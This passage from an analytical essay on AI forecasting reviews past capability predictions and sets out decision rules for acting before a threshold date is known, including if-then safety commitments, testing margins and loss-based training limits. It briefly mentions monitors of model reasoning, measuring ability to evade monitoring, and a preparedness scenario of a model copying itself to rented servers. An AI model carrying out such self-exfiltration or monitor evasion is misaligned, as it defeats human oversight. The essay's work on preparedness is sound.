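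Kurzweil (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, says that he also used computing power to predict when a machine would play chess at champion level. He worked out how many moves ahead it would have to look, then when special-purpose computers would be fast enough, and got 1998. This differs from the account based on 45 points a year, but both accounts date from after Deep Blue's win, and he may have used both methods. Chess programmers had already measured how much strength each extra ply adds, whereas for general intelligence Kurzweil had only one brain as a reference and no series of weaker machines that showed how ability rises with speed.

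### Whether the old forecasts have aged well

AI Futures Project thinks this kind of forecast has "a surprisingly good track record". It highlights Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, whose predictions hold up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. The evidence partly supports this view. In 2000, a forecast of human-level AI in the late 2020s sounded eccentric, but in 2026 many people who build AI expect it around then. Cotra's 2020 forecast used a much more careful version of the method, and its median of about 2050 now looks late to many of the same people.

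The comparison is hard to check because it relies on what contemporaries would "probably" have said, and AI Futures Project offers no survey from 2000. The 1989 chess survey, by contrast, recorded 43 people's answers to the same question, so readers can see that Kurzweil beat the median by two years.

The other difficulty is selection. Suppose 20 people each name a year at random between 2000 and 2099, and human-level AI arrives somewhere in the middle of that century. The chance that at least one of them is within three years of the right date is

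$$1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 77\%$$

If twenty forecasters choose dates at random and one happens to be right, that forecaster's method will look good to people who forget the other nineteen. Real forecasters don't choose at random, but many people have published dates for human-level AI, and readers in 2026 naturally look up the ones that still seem plausible. Moravec is also an odd example of success, because his first date has failed and his second is still 14 years away.

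Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts for the late 2020s cannot be checked against events yet. They agree with other forecasts, but some of those use the same basic method, and the newer forecasters knew about the older forecasts. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the olympiad bet, in which neither side named a date.

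| Forecast | Made in | What the forecaster extrapolated | Date forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, chess champion | 1986 | Program ratings | 1994 | 1997 |
| Kurzweil, chess champion | Late 1980s | Program ratings | 1998 | 1997 |
| Hsu and colleagues, chess champion | 1990 | Speed, converted to rating | 1992 at the earliest | 1997 |
| Yamashita, Go | 2011 | Program strength | About 2015 | 2016 |
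| Steinhardt's contestants, 50% on MATH | 2021 | A few low scores | 2025 | 2022 |
| Moravec, human-level AI | 1988 | Computing power | 2010 | Did not happen |
| Moravec, human-level AI | 1999 | Computing power | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil and Legg, human-level AI | About 2000 | Computing power | Late 2020s | Not yet due |

The first five forecasts were all accurate to within five years. Only one forecast based on the brain's computing power has come due, and it missed by at least 16 years. We would expect this pattern if the objection is right, but the evidence is weak because the second group has only one result. Human-level AI is also a much bigger step than winning at a board game, so trends might predict it badly even if someone could measure it on a scale.

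Coming within five years is also less impressive when the forecast covers only a few years. Hsu and colleagues thought they might need two years and needed seven. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected 50% on MATH to take four years, and it took less than one. A company that relied on either forecast would have had its plans upset as much as if it had used no trend.

Trends did well when forecasters had a long series that already came fairly close to the threshold, and when roughly the same kind of effort continued until the crossing. Putting the milestone on the measured scale wasn't enough without these conditions. Chess had decades of ratings that rose gradually towards the champion's, and computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years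 of earlier progress, and only one notable smaller jump, worth four years, in 2008. For MATH, forecasters had only a couple of scores near zero, and for the olympiad they had none. The Go series was long enough to give a fair date for the crossing, but it became useless for dating anything later once a large company used a new method.

A milestone that isn't measured on the same scale as the trend can also be dated if someone has measured how the two are related. Hsu and colleagues could convert speed into rating points because they had data from a dozen earlier programs, and even then the gain from added speed was shrinking. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil will have dated it thirty years ahead without any such measurement. His would be the best long-range forecast in the table, but it would still be hard to say why his estimate of the brain's computing power led to the right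 year and Moravec's led to 2010.

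## Deciding what to do when the crossing date is unknown

Many decisions about AI thresholds are usually choices between acting now and waiting a few months or a year, and they depend on the chance of crossing the threshold in that time. A forecaster may be able to estimate that chance roughly without being able to give a date. Similarly, a homeowner can decide whether to buy fire insurance by comparing the premium with the likely damage and the chance of a fire this year, without knowing when the house will burn.

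### When to act early

Let $p$ be the chance that the event happens in the next period, $H$ the harm that acting now would avoid if it does, and $c$ the cost of acting now instead of waiting. Acting now is worthwhile if

$$pH > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{H}$$

Suppose a government could spend $3 billion on an emergency income scheme for sudden mass layoffs, and the scheme would prevent $50 billion of harm if transformative AI arrived in the coming year. (Both figures are made up.) The government should set up the scheme if the chance of arrival in that year is above 6%.

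The table applies this to four threshold distributions. As in the earlier example, effective compute is 10^29 FLOP and grows 10.7-fold a year, so it reaches 10^30 FLOP in about a year.

| Centre of the distribution | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Median wait | Chance in the next year | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 3 | 2.4 years | 21% | $10.5 billion |
| 10^32 FLOP | 1.5 | 3.0 years | 7% | $3.5 billion |
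| 10^32 FLOP | 3 | 3.5 years | 11% | $5.5 billion |
| 10^35 FLOP | 3 | 5.9 years | 2.6% | $1.3 billion |

Forecasters can disagree about which of the first three distributions best describes the date and still agree that the scheme is worth $3 billion. The median date is also a poor guide to urgency. The second distribution has an earlier median than the third but a lower chance of arrival in the next year, because it is less spread out.

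The answer changes if the government can reverse the decision. Suppose that, for $1 billion, it could rent offices and hire staff for a year, then close the scheme if nothing had happened. The break-even chance falls to 2%, and the scheme is worthwhile under all four distributions. If the government is sure to need the scheme eventually, setting it up now rather than a year later costs only a year's interest on $3 billion. At 4%, that is $120 million, and a 0.24% chance is enough to justify it.

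A permanent ban on some kind of model gives up its benefits in every later year, along with the chance to decide later with better information. So when nobody knows the crossing date, reversible measures that sacrifice little should usually come long before permanent ones.

### If this ability appears, then this safeguard

A company can also decide in advance what it will do when an ability appears. For example, it might promise that if tests show a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such help and strong protection against theft. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, explain that these "if-then commitments" settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when the ability will appear.

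This only partly removes the need to forecast, because safeguards take time to build. A company that starts building them when a model crosses the dangerous threshold will be too late. It needs a warning level below the threshold, and how far below depends on how fast models improve.

Let $L$ be the time needed to put the safeguards in place and $D$ the time between tests, both in years. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test. The company finds out $D$ years later and needs another $L$ years to get ready. Over that time effective compute grows by $g(L+D)$ orders of magnitude, so the warning level $W$ must satisfy

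$$W \le \log_{10} E^* - g\,(L+D)$$

With $g = 1.03$, a lead time of six months and tests every three months, the margin is $1.03 \times 0.75 = 0.77$ orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. The company has to start work when effective compute is about a sixth of the dangerous amount.

| Time between tests | Safeguards take 3 months | Safeguards take 6 months | Safeguards take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
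| 3 months | 3.3× | 5.9× | 19× |
| 6 months | 5.9× | 10.7× | 35× |

Developers differ in how often they promise to test their models. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR in which 9 of 12 published safety policies specify how often the company will test. In their first frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised to test about every three months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind). In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. If it tested only that often and needed six months to build safeguards, it would need a sixfold to elevenfold margin.

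A test triggered by growth in compute also needs a margin. If a company tests only after each fourfold increase, compute can grow fourfold before the company notices the crossing, then another 3.3-fold while it builds the safeguards, for a total of about 13-fold.

Real progress is less steady than the formula assumes. At the usual pace, a nine-month margin is 10.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic was improving fast enough to use up that margin in about three months. A sensible company would therefore use its fastest recent growth rate in the formula, or test every new model before its own staff can use it.

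If-then commitments also depend on the company keeping them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint when nobody enforces it.

### When the threshold is uncertain as well

The margin formula requires a value for $E^*$. If the company has only a probability distribution for $E^*$, it can choose how large a risk of being late it will accept and subtract the margin from the corresponding percentile. With a 5% risk, it subtracts $g(L+D)$ from the 5th percentile, the level that has a 5% chance of being above the true threshold.

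If today's effective compute is near 10^28, Epoch AI's distribution for transformative AI (the third row of the first table) gives a 5% chance that the threshold lies below 10^28.7, after ruling out the levels already passed. Subtracting 0.77 from the exponent gives a warning level of about 10^27.9, which is roughly where the largest training runs are now. So someone who believes this distribution and accepts a 5% risk should start building safeguards today, although their median date is years away.

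Halving the standard deviation raises the warning level to 10^28.8 and gives the company another nine months before it has to start. So research that narrows the distribution is valuable even if it doesn't change the central date.

### Thresholds that people find only by crossing them

Economists have studied a similar problem with the climate. Parts of it, such as ice sheets, may change abruptly and irreversibly at some unknown temperature. If temperatures reach a new high without triggering such a change, people learn that the threshold is higher still, but they can learn exactly where it is only by crossing it.

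In a 1995 paper on groundwater, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied a well that salt water would permanently ruin if the water table fell below some unknown level. They found that it can be best to pump no more than the rain replaces, even when someone who knew the level would pump more. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger applied this kind of reasoning to the climate in *Watch Your Step* (2014). In their simulations, a policymaker who learns about the threshold should raise the carbon tax more steeply over time than one who ignores it. The best policy lowers peak warming by up to half a degree.

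The logic is easy to apply to compute. Let $b$ be the benefit of going up one more order of magnitude, $h$ the chance that this step crosses the threshold, and $V$ the loss if it does. Going further is worthwhile only if

$$b > hV$$

Under Epoch AI's distribution, $h$ is 11% for the step from 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP and 26% for the step from 10^32 to 10^33, so the benefit needed to justify a step more than doubles. Staying put is safe in the groundwater model because the well shows at once whether the water has fallen too far. It may not be safe for an AI company, which could already have crossed a threshold without knowing it, since developers can find new abilities in a model months after training it.

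The mathematician Häggström (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow to 50.

He is right that slowing down does not by itself prevent a crossing, only delays it a little. The delay helps if people use it to improve their tests or build safeguards. Slowing down also shrinks the margin that safeguards need, from a factor of six to a factor of 2.4 if growth halves. Whether stopping is better depends on $b$ and $V$, and the analogy assumes values that favor stopping, since a driver loses almost nothing by stopping and everything by going over the cliff.

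### Why groups fail to stop in time

Climate change and AI both involve several parties, each of whom would prefer that the others stop. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips were worth €0.10 each if kept, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15.

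In one version of the experiment, the students knew that their group needed to contribute 150 chips to avoid the loss. In another, they knew only that the number was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. They could announce nonbinding targets and pledges before contributing. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

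The payoffs explain why. If everyone else is doing their share towards a known threshold of 150, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the student about €0.15, plus the €0.05 payment, so the student still gains by keeping a €1 chip, even though doing so costs the group €2.

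More generally, if the range is $w$ chips wide, contributing one more €1 chip is in a student's own interest only if

$$\frac{15}{w} + 0.05 > 1$$

which requires a range of less than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width in a second experiment, published in 2014, and behaviour changed sharply on either side of such a line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never when it was wide.

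In experiments with students and small sums of money, groups facing an uncertain threshold could agree on a goal and then fail to contribute enough to reach it. This suggests that a shared target is not enough, which is discouraging for AI, where thresholds are uncertain by orders of magnitude. A company that holds back a training run gives up all the profit from it but reduces the danger only slightly if its competitors carry on. However, a handful of AI companies may find it easier to watch one another than the ten strangers in an experimental group do.

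### Common limits based on loss

Pachocki's common limits would replace the unknown threshold with a loss that companies choose and agree not to pass until they reach a safety milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to keep getting worse.

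Companies can follow such a rule without knowing where the danger lies. The margin is simpler too, because loss stops falling when a company stops training, so its safeguards needn't be ready before it reaches the limit. Suppose the companies instead set the limit at 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to begin, and planned to continue past it with new safeguards in place. They would then have to allow for the nine months of lead time and testing. At the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year, they would have to start work on the safeguards at a loss of 0.82, which OpenAI's public models have already passed. At the older pace of 0.022 a year, they could wait until 0.72.

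Kaplan's objections start from the fact that models with the same loss can have very different abilities. He points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss can still exceed that level.

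Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their measured loss worse without weakening the model. For example, a company could mix 5% random guessing into the model's predictions. Each correct token would keep at least 95% of its probability, so the loss would rise by at most $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.051. An increase of that size would offset four months of progress at the 2026 pace, and the company could remove the guessing after the measurement.

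An auditor with access to the training code would probably notice such cheating. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives a cruder example of a model that never produces the letter Z and so has infinite loss on any text containing it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who wrote the paper, expect people to catch gross cheating but worry about honest ambiguity, such as when a company trains its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other measures.

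The unit of measurement is a smaller problem. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 600, a company that splits it into 800 tokens reports a loss of 0.75 per token, and one that splits it into 1,000 reports 0.60. Testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this.

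Kaplan's last objection is that companies prevented by a limit from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's base models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, a limit on loss could fail to delay that event even if every company complied.

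They raise another difficulty with most limits, which is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company could train a model with nine times the effective compute as soon as a two-year limit ended, even with no new chips. That single jump is larger than the sixfold margin calculated above. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them elsewhere.

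Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add limits on other kinds of training later. Their position seems reasonable if the companies treat the proposal as a first step. But the move into reinforcement learning could leave people less safe if the companies thought the proposal was sufficient.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead measure general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the numbers. These measures are closer to the events people worry about, but somebody still has to choose the level at which a company must stop. A general index, like loss, doesn't supply that level. Anthropic's policy already sets a level for how much AI speeds up research.

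### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

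The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated how much the pause would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the median delay at two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it. The delay is short because most research continues during the pause, so the next training run starts later but can use better methods.

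Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve its successors, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. The estimates for these waits are larger.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
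| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest come from Lifland. A waiting period applies to every generation of models, so its effects add up, whereas the pause happens once. But the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The group's simulations also did not predict the speed-up it inferred in November, which is another reason not to take the exact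 number of days seriously.

Even with a delay of only two or three days, the pause was useful because it gives Anthropic six more weeks to protect the next model before training it. All six weeks count towards the lead time $L$ for that model's safeguards. The pause gives governments and other companies very little extra time before a dangerous capability arrives somewhere.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. They disagree mainly about whether safe development is possible within a year or two and whether China would agree to slow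 down, and a better estimate of $E^*$ would not settle either question.

### Preparing the response instead of the forecast

Governments can also prepare for an event without estimating its probability. Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year. An undated threshold can easily be left off such a list. Being on the list doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza headed the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

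Their alternative, published in August 2026, starts by planning the response. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today. Officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal power they would need to shut the computers down, even if they don't know whether this will happen in 2027 or 2037.

In this method, planners first write eight varied scenarios for each kind of threat by combining three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the harm is intended. They then rate each government capability against each scenario, asking whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

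In a pilot covering biological attacks, hacking, loss of control over AI and the concentration of power, the capabilities to get institutions to act and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. Governments would need to prepare most capabilities in advance to use them in time. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

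The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most twice each, so the ranking is just an illustration. It also depends on the choice of scenarios. American emergency planners once used 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed their list of capabilities towards it. A finance ministry also can't work out how much to spend this year from a list of useful capabilities alone. It still needs the chance $p$ in the decision rule. The method is most convincing for preparations that are cheap and would help with several kinds of disaster.

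### The case against acting without a date

Delay would also harm people if AI would bring the benefits that Amodei expects. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent 5% of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay of 126 days would mean about a million more deaths. That is a great loss to accept as a precaution against something that may be decades away.

The decision rule can account for this if $c$ includes those lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay that leads to a million deaths saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000. People who take extinction seriously will consider that a low threshold. But a delay may not lower the risk at all if nobody improves the safeguards in that time, or if a less careful company takes the lead.

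The other objection is that people can always say the threshold is near. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of it. The precaution did little harm because OpenAI could reverse it. A permanent restriction based on the same fear would have been a mistake, but nobody could have proved that at the time, because nobody knew where the threshold was and it could have been close.

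The threshold distributions used above are open to this complaint. They make each further factor of ten in compute look riskier than the last, so a forecaster who never revises them will sound more alarmed with every uneventful year.

The result changes if the forecaster allows for the possibility that the whole view is wrong. Suppose the forecaster initially gives equal probability to two views, one in which the event has a 20% chance each year and one in which it has a 1% chance. The overall chance for the first year is 10.5%. After five years without the event, the forecaster should give the 20% view a probability of 26%, and the chance for the next year falls to 5.9%. After ten years without the event, it falls to 3.0%.

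The $3 billion scheme in the first example has a break-even chance of 6%, so the government should set it up in year one but would have no reason to start it after five years without a crossing. Even after ten such years, it could still justify the version that costs $1 billion a year and can be closed. Anyone who warns of a nearby threshold should therefore say in advance how many years, or orders of magnitude of compute, without a crossing would change their mind.
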